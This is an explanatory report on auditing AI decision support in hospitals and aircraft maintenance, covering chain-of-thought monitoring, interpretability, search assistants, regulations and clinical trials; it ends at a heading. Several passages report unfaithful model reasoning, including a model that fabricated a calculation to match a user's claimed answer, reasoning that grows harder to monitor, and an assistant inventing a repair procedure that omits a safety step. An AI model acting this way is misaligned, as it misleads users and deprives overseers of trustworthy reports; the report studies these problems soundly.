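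Even at 78%, a hospital would get many false alarms. If 100 of every 10,000 answers were misled, the monitor would flag 78 of them and wrongly flag 495 others, so about one alarm in seven would be real. The monitor could still be useful for choosing which answers a pharmacist should review.

Newer models may need written reasoning less. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which measured the length of competition mathematics problem that a model can solve half the time without writing any reasoning. The figure was 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.9 minutes for GPT-6 Astra, although AISI warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. Astra's written reasoning was also more compressed and contained more unclear phrases. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI says that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than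 its predecessor's and that auditors need techniques beyond reading it.

The trend across models varies by developer and measure. According to Davies and Bearman, Anthropic's own audits consistently find some unfaithful reasoning, but less of it in the company's more powerful models. Google DeepMind describes the reasoning of Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than that of earlier models but still legible and informative. The companies use different tests, and none reports a full set covering the different ways reasoning can be unfaithful.

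### What a customer can store

A hospital can log only what the provider's interface returns. Linzmayer and Elhadad, citing the companies' statements and documentation as of August 2026, report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google withhold the full reasoning of their leading models. According to Davies and Bearman, they do so because competitors could train their own models on the reasoning and because it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out.

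Customers can get summaries instead of the full reasoning, but some summaries are missing. In AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, up to 80% were missing on long simulated cyberattacks. A short question about a dose is a very different task, so a hospital would have to measure the rate on its own questions. A summary is also further removed from the model's computation than the full reasoning, because it can omit something the full reasoning mentioned.

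In 2025, the three companies' interfaces also returned encrypted blocks or signatures, which the customer's software sent back so that the model could continue its earlier reasoning. An operator can store an encrypted block and use a hash to show that it is unchanged, but cannot read it.

| Arrangement | What the operator can store | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model, answer only | The answer and any explanation in it | Often omits what steered the answer |
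| Hosted model with summaries | The answer and a summary, when one arrives | The operator cannot compare the summary with the full reasoning |
| Hosted model with encrypted reasoning | A block that only the provider can read | An investigator depends on the provider |
| Open model on the operator's own hardware | The full written reasoning | The reasoning may still be unfaithful |

Some outsiders get the full text. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, received raw reasoning from several developers for a risk assessment in early 2026. Davies and Bearman recommend regular access for embedded evaluators, governments and accredited researchers. Their list omits hospitals and repair stations, so even if developers agreed, someone investigating the bolt incident would probably need a regulator or an accredited body to obtain the text.

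Operators of open models such as GPT-OSS-120B and the DeepSeek models, however, can see everything the model writes, and a repair station could store it with the prompt. The station should record whether each stored text is full reasoning, a summary or an explanation written for the user, because omission rates differ widely among the three.

### Looking inside the model

Interpretability research tries to read a model's computation without relying on what the model writes. The best-known medical example is in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), in which Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the case of a woman 30 weeks pregnant with pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly abnormal liver tests. Asked for one other symptom to check for, the model suggested visual disturbances. That symptom would support a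 diagnosis of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, but the model had not named the condition.

To find out whether the model had nonetheless represented the diagnosis, the researchers built an attribution graph. They had first trained a second network to imitate the model's main processing units using millions of features, of which only a few are active at a time. A feature usually responds to something recognisable, and researchers label it by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. For one particular prompt, they then calculated how much each active feature $s$ contributes directly to each later feature $t$:

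$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the activity of the first feature and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection between the two for that prompt. The graph links the words of the prompt, through these features, to the next token of the answer. The researchers removed the weak links and grouped related features by hand. The graph also contains error terms for the parts of the computation that the features do not capture.

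In the medical case, features for pregnancy, high blood pressure and the other findings fed into features for pre-eclampsia, which fed into features for its further symptoms. The graph was only a hypothesis, because it came partly from the imitation of the model. To test it, the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features in the original model and ran the prompt again. This follows the same logic as deleting a passage, but the deletion takes place inside the model. The model then suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits a gallbladder or bile duct problem. This is good evidence that the suspected diagnosis helped to produce the first suggestion.

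The paper also used a graph to check written reasoning. The researchers gave the model a calculation it could not do internally, along with a user's claim that the answer was 4. The model wrote out what looked like an ordinary calculation, but the graph showed that it had worked backwards from the 4 to choose an intermediate value that would produce it. Someone reading only the written reasoning could have seen that the value was wrong, but not that the model had chosen it to reach the user's answer.

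The researchers gained satisfying insight from their graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, a graph covers only part of the mechanism and does not explain, for example, why the model attends to particular earlier words.

By late 2026 this method was not routinely used to check individual answers. Tigges and colleagues' work on individual neurons may make the parts easier to label, but building a graph would still require the model's weights and activations, which customers of hosted models do not have. A repair station with an open model would also need a second model trained to imitate it and a specialist to interpret the result. For now, such methods seem more useful to developers looking for recurring faults than to an investigator with one disputed torque value.

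### A rationale and a record

Finance has the same difficulty with trading software. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of language-model trading agents, concludes that "rationales are not records". A rationale is what an agent writes about why it acted, while a record is evidence of what it received and did, preferably kept by something other than the agent. This distinction also applies to decision support. The survey concludes that an auditor should treat an agent's explanation as a claim to test.

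Their invented example is an agent that buys shares because someone has altered a headline in its news feed. The agent explains that an analyst upgraded the company. This explanation may be completely faithful, because the agent did rely on the headline, but a reviewer also needs to know that the original news source never published it. The agent also puts its holding at 3,000 shares, while the broker's statement shows 2,800. Improving the agent's explanations would not reveal either problem.

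The survey ranks evidence roughly as an auditor would, starting with the agent's own account. The torque case has a counterpart at each level:

| Kind of evidence | In the torque case |
|---|---|
| The system's own account | "C-014 is the current revision" |
| Internal records | The log shows that all three passages came from revision C |
| Repeating or stress-testing the decision | The answer becomes 51 N·m when the passages say 51 |
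| Inspecting the model | A graph links the figure in C-014 to the answer |
| Outside confirmation | The current manual says 38 N·m; an electronic wrench recorded 45 |

The table ranks the evidence by how far a reviewer can trust it, but each kind is useful for a different question. The manual shows that the advice was wrong and the wrench shows that the technician followed it, but neither explains the model's choice. Although the written reasoning is the weakest item in the table, it is the only easily obtained one that suggests why the model gave no warning. An investigator could use it to choose the next experiment, for example by changing the heading of C-014 from "Revision C" to "Withdrawn" and checking whether a warning appears.

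Few systems keep enough records for such a review. Ren and colleagues checked whether studies of trading agents recorded the inputs with their times, the reasoning, the link from each order to its purpose, the model version and any human intervention. None recorded all five, and reasoning text was among the items recorded most often. Their coding is provisional, partly because they could read only summaries of some studies, but the imbalance is plausible because reasoning text is easy to save.

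They also suggest that every statement in an explanation must cite a record, so that readers do not have to rely on the agent's word. For the bolt, the explanation could cite the retrieval log to show that the assistant received only passages from revision C, and the alteration test to show that its answer followed the figure in those passages. It could also quote the model's claim that C-014 was current, labelled as something the model wrote. If a regulator asked for the basis of the recommendation, the repair station could defend each of these statements, but it could not explain why the warning was missing.

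## Search assistants for aircraft technicians

A repair station would have much less to explain if the language model never wrote the advice. *A Compliance-Preserving Retrieval System for Aircraft MRO Task Search* (Jo, 2026) describes a prototype of this kind for airline maintenance, repair and overhaul (MRO). The technician types a question, gets a ranked list of task titles, and opens one in the airline's existing certified document viewer. The model ranks the titles but never receives the text of the procedures, so it cannot misstate a torque value or leave out a warning.

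Aircraft manuals can run to tens of thousands of pages, and Jo cites field reports that technicians spend up to 30% of their working time looking for the right procedure. The manuals follow a chapter system from the Air Transport Association. To find the procedure for removing a brake, a technician goes through Landing Gear, Brake System, Gear Brake and Removal, choosing from dozens of options at each level. Keyword search is not much help when "Brake Valve Removal" and "Brake Shuttle Valve Removal" are separate tasks in different branches.

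### Ranking titles instead of writing answers

For each task, Jo's system joins the titles along this path and turns the result into an embedding. It leaves out the text of the procedure, which changes far more often than the titles. When a new revision alters a torque value, the embedding stays the same and the technician reads the new value in the viewer. The search therefore cannot rank a withdrawn passage above the current one, as happened in the invented torque case. The airline could still load the wrong revision into the viewer, but it has to guard against that with or without an assistant.

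The search first picks the 50 tasks that best match the question. A language model then receives the question and the identifiers, paths and titles of these tasks, and has to return only their positions in a better order, such as [3, 15, 7, 1, ...]. If the model returns anything else, the program keeps the original order.

This makes the model's contribution unusually easy to audit. An operator can log the list before and after reranking, and a reviewer can judge whether the new order was sensible. The reviewer can't tell from the log why the model ranked one task above another, but this matters less when the model outputs only numbers that point to approved documents.

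The system keeps a second copy of the manual text so that technicians can preview a task before opening it. A vision-language model extracted this text from images of the pages, with a character error rate of 1.85% on 40 manuals for the Airbus A320 and Boeing 737 families. Some of these errors could be in digits, so a technician should not work from the preview.

### Two evaluations

Jo first tested the search on 49,643 synthetic queries, which GPT-4o generated from the titles of 8,229 tasks in publicly available Boeing 737 manual indexes. Some of the queries contain deliberate typing errors.

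| Search method | Right task ranked first | Right task in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 46.8% | 73.1% |
| Embeddings only | 60.7% | 85.3% |
| Embeddings, reranked by Qwen3-4B | 72.6% | 91.0% |
| Embeddings, reranked by Llama 3.3 70B | 79.2% | 91.6% |

Jo treats the top-five rate as the main measure because technicians already routinely compare five to ten similar procedures. By that measure, the small Qwen model does almost as well as the large Llama model. On the maintenance manual, typing errors reduced the top-five rate of keyword search from 87.6% to 63.4%, but reduced the rate with Llama only from 91.8% to 89.0%.

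GPT-4o wrote each query with the task title in its prompt, so every query describes an existing task, usually in words related to the title. But a technician with a puzzling defect may not know which task to ask for.

In the second evaluation, ten licensed technicians at a Korean airline, with one to ten years of experience, each searched for ten tasks, once in English and once in Korean. The manual was only in English. The right task was among the first ten results in 179 of 197 searches (90.9%), with rates of 95.9% in English and 86.0% in Korean. A search took 18 seconds on average, including opening the page to check it. The technicians estimated that finding the same procedures by their usual methods took 6.35 minutes, and had taken 15.41 minutes early in their careers.

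Jo gave participants the official title of each task and asked them to put it in their own words, so they knew what they were looking for and could recognise it on sight. Much of a real six-minute lookup may go into working out which task applies, which the study did not test. It also compared times measured in a mock viewer with times recalled from memory, as Jo acknowledges. Some of the time saving is probably real, because the estimates could be far off without erasing a twentyfold difference, but an airline should not plan on the reported 95% reduction.

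Ten people are enough to show that licensed technicians can use the system and to expose common kinds of failure. One technician typed "l2 ceiling pnl remove", where "L2" means the second door on the left, and the search did not find "Aft Entry Ceiling Panel Removal". Another query, "apu fuel drain mast", left out the words that distinguish that drain mast procedure from several others. People in a hurry are likely to type this kind of shorthand.

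Ten people are too few to pin down the success rate. Jo gives a 95% confidence interval of 86.0% to 94.1%, which treats all 197 searches as independent. But each person made about 20 of them, and some people phrase queries better than others. If each person makes $m$ searches and the results of one person's searches have a correlation of $\rho$, the effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

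If the correlation were only 0.1, the 197 searches would carry about as much information as 69 independent ones, and the interval would widen to roughly 82% to 96%. The choice of tasks adds uncertainty, since the study used ten of the 7,834 in the index.

Risky habits are even harder to detect. Suppose one technician in ten tends to open the first result and start work without comparing it with the others. A sample of ten would have a 35% chance of including no one with this habit. Jo's study would probably have missed the habit anyway, because the participants already knew the right answer.

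### What the maintenance rules require

Jo argues that regulations require technicians to read the certified manual itself, even when generated text has the same meaning, and that this rules out standard RAG. Jo cites section 43.13 of Title 14 of the US Code of Federal Regulations, which requires people who maintain aircraft to use the methods in the manufacturer's current manual, or other methods acceptable to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). This reading is stricter than the text, which governs how technicians do the work, not how they find the instructions. Jo's design still makes compliance much easier to show, because technicians can point to the manual page they worked from instead of having to show that a paraphrase was accurate.

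The US rules are also less strict about revisions than the phrase "current manual" suggests. The FAA (2010) explained in a legal interpretation that using an earlier version of a manual does not by itself prove a violation. The agency would have to show why the earlier version was unacceptable, for example because a later rule had invalidated it.

Section 145.109(d) also requires repair stations to keep maintenance manuals, service bulletins and similar documents "current and accessible" during the relevant work (eCFR, *Equipment, materials, and data requirements*). The FAA published a final rule on 10 November 2026 that removes this duty from 11 January 2027, according to ARSA's *Final Rule Alleviates "Current Data" Burden* (2026). ARSA, a trade association for repair stations, had petitioned for the change in 2019, arguing that keeping current copies of documents irrelevant to the work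 had no safety benefit. Repair stations must still keep the data they need for their work.

After the change, a US investigator will have less reason to check whether the station held the latest manual and more reason to check whether the method used was acceptable. Having an old revision in an assistant's index will not automatically be illegal, but it could still lead to a damaged part.

Under point 145.A.45 of the EU rules, a maintenance organisation must hold and use applicable current maintenance data. Point 145.A.50 allows only authorised certifying staff to release an aircraft to service, after verifying that the organisation has properly completed the work. Point 145.A.55 requires the organisation to keep detailed records for three years, including those that prove it met the conditions for release.

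The US record is short. eCFR's *Content, form, and disposition of maintenance, preventive maintenance, rebuilding, and alteration records* gives the text of section 43.9, which applies to most maintenance outside the airlines' own programmes. An invented entry for a brake replacement might look like this:

| Required content | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| A description of the work, or a reference to acceptable data | Replaced left main gear brake, manual tasks 32-41-41-000-801 and 32-41-41-400-801 |
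| The completion date | 3 September 2026 |
| The name of the person who did the work, if someone else approves it | J. Park |
| The signature, certificate number and kind of certificate of the person approving it | M. Ruiz, 3120457, mechanic |

The FAA's advisory circular *AC 43 9C CHG 2* explains that the description should be detailed enough for someone unfamiliar with the job to understand what the technician did and how. For extensive work, a reference to technical data can replace a long description.

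None of the four items concerns how the technician found the procedure, so a technician who used Jo's system and one who searched the index by hand would leave identical records. An investigator could learn from the entry which tasks the technician followed and might notice that one was wrong. The investigator would need the assistant's log to find out whether the assistant had ranked the right task eleventh, just off the screen, and section 43.9 does not require anyone to keep that log.

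### Whether reading the page verifies the search

In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed a principle for deciding how much assurance such tools need. It wrote that tools "whose outputs are fully and independently verified may not require qualification" (EASA, 2026). Qualification means formally showing that a tool is dependable enough for its intended use. If people rely on a tool's output in safety-related work without such verification, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. The paper presents the agency's approach and is not a rule.

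Jo's design seems to meet the condition, because the technician reads the approved procedure before acting. The technician can then confirm that the task applies to this aircraft and part, but not whether the search missed a more relevant task, which would not appear on the screen.

Many of these misses are harmless. In Jo's study, the right task was missing from the top ten in about 9% of searches. A technician who sees that none of the ten fits will look the procedure up by hand and lose a few minutes. A miss is dangerous when the list contains a plausible alternative, such as the removal of a different brake valve. If one miss in 20 misled the technician in this way, a figure invented for illustration, about one search in 220 would lead to the wrong procedure. Jo's study could not have measured the actual rate because the participants knew the correct title.

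A search can also find the right procedure but miss an important part of it. *Reducing Technician Search Burden* (Ha, Islam and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from a study of an assistant for the Cessna 172, a small aircraft common in general aviation. Asked which caution applies when installing a certain avionics unit in its rack, the assistant retrieved page 333, where the removal and installation section begins, but missed page 336, where the caution appears after two pages of figures. Someone who checked page 333 would see the right section for the right unit and still not know about the caution.

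A technician with the whole manual open would probably turn the page and see it, so an assistant that opens the full procedure in a viewer allows better verification than one that displays single pages. Even a complete procedure may not be enough. Ha and colleagues cite an earlier report in which work on one electrical connector of an Airbus A320 required 62 manual sections and 11 other documents. Jo's evaluation counts a search as successful if it finds one target task, so it does not measure how well the system would support a job like that.

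For a fully independent check, a technician would have to look for the procedure another way, such as through the manual's table of contents, which would use up most of the time saved. An airline could do this for a sample of searches and calculate how often the assistant misses something. But it would then be relying on the tool's measured performance, which is closer to qualifying the tool than to verifying each output.

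The qualification could reasonably be light. Technicians already miss things when they search by hand, and presumably nobody qualifies a PDF reader's search function. In Jo's benchmark, keyword search left the correct result out of its top five far more often than the new system did. The main reason for caution is that people may stop looking sooner when a tool is usually right. EASA warns that operators may over-trust AI outputs and that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough.

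### Assistants that return more than titles

Other designs save the technician more reading by returning an answer. The most restrained copies the answer from the manual word for word. *SEBRAG* (Signé, Belkacem and colleagues, ICTIR 2025), from Airbus Protect and the University of Toulouse, describes this approach. The program numbers every word in the retrieved passages. The language model then returns only a document identifier and the positions of the answer's first and last words, and ordinary software copies out that text. For example, if the question is what a light aircraft is used for, the model should return positions 149 to 153, and the technician sees "sporting, recreation and tourist flying".

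Every word on the screen then comes from the manual, but the model can still select the wrong words. Signé and colleagues first gave two models an exact string and asked them to locate it. When the words were numbered, Llama 3.3 70B selected exactly the right span 59% of the time, and a version of it trained on output from DeepSeek-R1 did so 76% of the time. Without the numbers, both did so less than 7% of the time.

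On 100 questions about the light aircraft's manual, extraction brought the DeepSeek version's answers closer to the reference answers by most measures than ordinary RAG did, but moved Llama's further away. Extraction raised an automatic score of how consistent the answers were with their sources from 0.84 to 0.94 for Llama and from 0.79 to 0.93 for the DeepSeek version, which is roughly what one would expect when the answers are copied text. A more serious problem, noted in the paper, is that a model forced to extract something will do so even when the passages do not contain the answer.

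The Cessna assistant goes further and writes a full answer. It stores each of the manual's 961 pages as an image, retrieves the five that best match the question and passes them to GPT-4.1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 generated 400 test questions, which two maintenance researchers and two certified mechanics reviewed. The five retrieved pages included about 93% of the relevant pages overall, with 100% for specifications and 84% for diagrams.

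A language model can turn a failed search into an incorrect procedure. When Ha and colleagues asked how to remove the VHF radio antenna, the search missed the procedure on page 337 and returned page 338, which has only a diagram, and four other wrong pages. GPT-4.1 still wrote a five-step procedure from the diagrams. It left out the manual's first step, setting the master switch to off, and told the technician to disconnect the cable before removing the screws, the reverse of the manual's order.

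With the same search error, a system that only lists pages would have shown a diagram and no procedure. The technician would have noticed the gap and probably turned back one page. The generated answer filled the gap with plausible steps, which made the error much harder to see. Its note that it was based on figures and diagrams might have warned a careful reader. Word-for-word extraction would have prevented the invented steps, but even if the search had found page 337, an extract that started at the second step would also have left out the master switch.

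The study's overall score would not reliably reveal such omissions. Ha and colleagues report an average of 87.2% similarity in meaning between the generated answers and the reference answers. In one example, the assistant gave exactly the right torque range, 450 to 500 inch-pounds, but its answer scored 86.6%, slightly below average. If a fully correct answer can score below average, the score is a poor measure of whether an answer is safe to follow. Ha and colleagues also did not test the assistant with technicians, so the time savings they expect are a projection.

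*Beyond Maintenance Manual Multimodal RAG* (Ha and Islam, 2026), a follow-up study on an aircraft engine, added a list of the tools each job needs. The list comes from a table the researchers compiled by hand, so anyone can check it. It was correct for six of eight test questions and incomplete for the other two, because the program had matched the generated answer to too narrow a part of the manual. Omitting a spanner is a minor error, but the incomplete lists would have looked just like complete ones.

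Companies already sell such assistants. The US company webAI claims that its system cut the search for documents during one engine change from 16 hours to 20 minutes. Maintworld's *AI Cuts Aircraft Engine-Change Manual Searches From 16 Hours to 20 Minutes* notes that the operator is unnamed and that nobody has independently verified the figure. The system runs on an iPad and shows the source page with each answer.

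Rossi, Mariani and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion about generated advice for naval equipment. In *Where is My Troubleshooting Procedure?*, they found that RAG can help operators react quickly to signs of failure, but that operators need to cross-check its recommendations before acting on them.

### Putting a number on what the system misses

If technicians cannot see what a search has missed, the operator can at least try to control how often it misses something. Dela Peña, Clariza and Aballiar-Vista (2026), in *Evidence-Grounded Decision Support for Aircraft Line Maintenance*, do this for a related task. Their system reads a short description of a defect, suggests codes for the aircraft system involved and retrieves similar past cases, but does not write instructions. They developed and tested it on 4,430 events from 2021 to 2023 in the FAA's database of service difficulty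 reports.

The classifier's top-ranked code was right only 50.9% of the time, and its top three included the right code 68.3% of the time. The system therefore suggests more or fewer codes depending on how uncertain the case is, rather than a fixed number. The method, called split conformal prediction, is meant to include the right code in at least 90% of cases.

It works by setting aside some reports with known codes for calibration. For each one, the program computes a score $s_i$ that is high when the classifier considered the correct code unlikely. It then finds a threshold $\hat{q}$ and includes every code $y$ that scores at or below it for a new report $x$:

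$$\hat{q} = \text{the } \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil\text{-th smallest of } s_1, \dots, s_n \qquad\qquad C(x) = \{\, y : s(x,y) \le \hat{q} \,\}$$

Here $n$ is the number of calibration reports and $\alpha$ is the acceptable rate of misses. Dela Peña and colleagues used 10% of their data for calibration, or about 443 reports. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the threshold is the 400th smallest score. If a new report is like the calibration reports, its score is equally likely to take any of the 444 possible ranks, so the chance that it falls at or below the threshold is at least 400/444, or 90.1%. This holds even if the classifier is poor, because a poor classifier produces larger sets. In the test on later events, the sets included the right code 91.9% of the time.

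This guarantee requires large sets. Since the top three codes included the right one in only 68.3% of cases, the sets must have contained four or more codes in at least 23.6% of cases to reach 91.9%. The system marks some cases for human review instead of giving a suggestion.

The guarantee also depends on new reports resembling the calibration reports closely enough that shuffling the two together would make no statistical difference, a property called exchangeability. Reports from a station that uses its own abbreviations or services different aircraft could break this assumption. The system performed worse when Dela Peña and colleagues tested it on previously unseen stations.

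Even when the assumption holds, the 90% is an average over all reports. If common codes make up 90% of reports and the sets include the right code for 95% of those reports, the overall figure would still reach 90% with the right code included for only 45% of reports with rare codes. This matters because the codes in these data were heavily imbalanced and a rare fault can be dangerous.

An airline could apply the same method to Jo's search. It would need real queries for which an expert had identified the right task. It could then set the length of each list so that the right task appears in, for example, 95% of searches. Technicians still could not tell whether a particular list was missing the right task, which is the one error they can't catch by reading the page. But the airline would have an estimate of how often this happens, and could use it to argue how much qualification the tool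 needs.

### A nuclear plant's document search

Nuclear plants also have huge collections of controlled documents. In November 2024, the utility Pacific Gas and Electric announced that its Diablo Canyon plant in California would use Neutron Enterprise, Atomic Canyon's assistant for searching the plant's technical documents.

The main US quality-assurance rule for nuclear plants, Appendix B to 10 CFR Part 50, long predates language models and does not mention them. It requires plants to follow documented instructions for work that affects quality, and to have authorised people approve those instructions and any changes to them. If an engineer uses the assistant to find a procedure and then works from the approved copy, these controls apply as before. A generated summary has not been approved this way, so an engineer who worked from one would probably not comply with the rule.

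Up to this point the rule, much like the aviation rules, controls the document and the work but not the search. But Appendix B also requires a plant to determine the cause of any significant quality problem and act to prevent a repeat. If an engineer followed the wrong procedure because the assistant had missed the right one, the plant would have to find that out, which would be difficult without a log of the search.

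## What records show about clinicians who review generated advice

Advice about a patient is harder to check than a torque value, so the main safeguard is often the clinician's judgement. An audit trail may record that judgement only as a click on "accept". Some of the most detailed evidence about whether and how clinicians review advice before accepting it comes from Penda Health, which runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya.

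### AI Consult at Penda Health

Most Penda patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of academic training and a year's internship. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied AI Consult, a tool that checks the officer's work during the visit. When the officer fills in a key field of the electronic record, such as the diagnosis or the medications, the software sends the record so far to GPT-4o. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green means no concern, yellow appears as a bell that the officer may ignore, and red opens a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before continuing. The officer can then change the plan or keep it.

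AI Consult's prompt contains a fixed summary of clinical guidelines, some facts about Penda's clinics and examples of good alerts. It does not use retrieval, so the study provides no evidence about search errors. But the officers, like users of a RAG assistant, had to decide whether generated advice was right.

Penda randomly gave half of the officers at each of 15 clinics access to the tool. The study compared 57 officers who had it with 49 who did not, over 39,579 visits between January and April 2025. (The abstract gives 39,849, but the two groups, with 20,589 and 18,990 visits, add up to 39,579.) A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which group a visit came from, rated the notes of 5,666 randomly chosen visits on five-point scales. A score of 1 or 2 counted as a clinically meaningful error. These are the results for March and April, after a month in which the officers got used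 to the tool:

| Kind of error | Relative reduction with AI Consult (95% interval) | Visits per error avoided |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 31.8% (21.9% to 40.5%) | 11.3 |
| Investigations | 10.3% (1.0% to 18.8%) | 27.8 |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% (6.9% to 24.2%) | 18.1 |
| Treatment | 12.7% (6.8% to 18.3%) | 13.9 |

These figures imply that the physicians found diagnostic errors in about a third of visits without the tool and treatment errors in more than half. Pairs of physicians who rated the same visit agreed only somewhat more often than chance. Random disagreement tends to hide differences between groups, so it is unlikely to have created the effect. The physicians also saw only the notes, which is more worrying. By the end of the study, officers with AI Consult were writing about 600 characters per note and the others about 490, so part of the improvement may be in the writing rather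 than the care. OpenAI, which makes the model, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

Penda also telephoned patients eight days after their visit. Of those who answered, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that chance could easily explain. Fewer than 40% of patients gave an answer.

### What the alert logs added

Penda needed its logs to find out whether officers acted on the advice, though the physicians' ratings and the phone calls did not depend on any record of the alerts. Penda also ran AI Consult in "shadow mode" for the officers without access, recording the alerts they would have received but not displaying them.

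Penda's main measure was the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the last check in at least one category was still red. At the start, the rate was 35% to 40% in both groups, so showing the alerts made almost no difference at first. By the end, it had fallen to 20% among officers who could see the alerts and was still 40% among those who could not.

Several changes came close together. Engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds because some alerts had been arriving too late to be useful. Coaches persuaded officers to write their notes during the visit, because those who wrote them afterwards might get a warning about a medicine that the patient had already collected. Colleagues at each clinic presented cases in which an alert had helped. Each officer also received their left-in-red rate and their rank among their peers.

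The reduction in treatment errors was 4.3% in the first month, too small to distinguish from zero, and 12.7% in the main period. Korom and colleagues credit the active support, which seems plausible, although the study cannot separate its effect from that of the faster software. *A Mixed-Methods Evaluation of Clinician Experiences and Adoption Patterns* reports a similar rise at Penda with an earlier version, which officers had to open with a button. Use of that version grew from 4% to 47% of consultations over eight months in 2024, also with organised support for staff.

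Officers also seem to have learned from the alerts. In the logs, the share of visits in which a first check came back red fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group and hardly changed in the other group. The officers may have been making fewer mistakes, or they may have learned what to write to avoid a pop-up.

The colours were only a rough guide to quality. The physicians found diagnostic errors in 46.2% of visits that ended with a red diagnosis alert, but also in 20.5% of those that ended in green. For investigations, the colour had no clear relation to the error rate.

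An infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after a visit early in the study. AI Consult had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. Nobody could establish whether the clinician saw them, because the red alerts did not always appear on the screen and Penda was not yet tracking acknowledgements. A log therefore needs to record separately whether each warning was produced, displayed and acknowledged.

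### The randomised follow-up

A second study, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026), tested whether the tool helped patients. It randomised 103 clinical officers and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to higher-level care and a missed diagnosis.

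Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial was sized to detect a halving of failures, so a large benefit is unlikely but a modest one remains possible. As in the first study, officers with the tool wrote better notes.

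Six Kenyan family physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial. They rated the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8% of cases, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4.2%. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The physicians considered the officer's decision justified in only 284 cases.

Even if every outright rejection was unjustified, 484 of the 716 unjustified decisions came from officers who followed the advice in part or in full. Most of the advice was good, so these officers probably erred most often by following too little of it. A log with only "accepted" and "rejected" would have no category for these cases, which were the majority.

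### When the advice is wrong

In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) studied the earlier, on-request version used at Penda by having physicians review 1,469 records from 2024. The physicians found actively harmful recommendations in only 115 (7.8%), but 67 of these recommendations appeared in the officer's final notes. Some may have matched what the officer had already planned. Officers changed their notes in only 38% of visits overall, so they do not seem to have been especially resistant to the harmful advice.

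Penda's own quality team had earlier audited 100 cases from the same version and found nothing unsafe in the 99 it could assess. If the true rate was 7.8%, that result had a chance of about 1 in 3,000. The two groups of reviewers probably applied different standards, which gives operators a reason to have outsiders repeat their audits.

Researchers in Pakistan tested how wrong advice affects physicians' diagnoses in a trial from June to August 2025. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in how language models work and how to evaluate their output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians got unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations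 for three of the cases. About 70% of participants in each group chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

| Measure | Error-free advice (22 physicians) | Errors in three of six cases (22 physicians) | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

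These averages include the three cases with sound advice. If the errors affected only the other three, and all six were about equally hard, the physicians' first choice was right in roughly 62% of the cases with wrong advice. The trial had no group without AI, so it does not show that the physicians would have done better alone. The advice was also wrong half the time, far more often than at Penda.

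The training evidently did not prevent over-reliance. A follow-up study, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), gave 72 trained physicians advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. One group also saw the model's benchmark score and a traffic-light signal for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other language models. That group scored 7.6 points higher. These physicians may have examined doubtful advice more carefully or simply trusted the signal, and the scores are consistent with both explanations.

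In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment closest to a hospital RAG assistant. They built CORA, which searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook and cites passages with its answers. Each of 46 physicians answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw CORA's answer and rated whether each cited passage supported it. They could change their own answer only after rating the passages. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, though some of the gain may have come from a second look at the question.

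Because the physicians answered first, the researchers could calculate two rates:

$$\text{adoption} = \frac{\text{changed to CORA's correct answer}}{\text{physician wrong, CORA right}} = \frac{110}{171} = 64.3\%$$

$$\text{resistance} = \frac{\text{kept own correct answer}}{\text{physician right, CORA wrong}} = \frac{31}{48} = 64.6\%$$

Both would be 100% if physicians always knew when to trust the assistant. Resistance was much higher when physicians thought that none of the cited passages supported CORA's wrong answer. They kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 such cases, compared with 8 of 23 when they thought that at least one passage supported CORA's answer. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not vary the citations experimentally, so wrong answers with convincing citations may also have come from harder questions. But the large difference suggests that a relevant-looking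 citation can make a wrong answer harder to catch.

### What a logged acceptance proves

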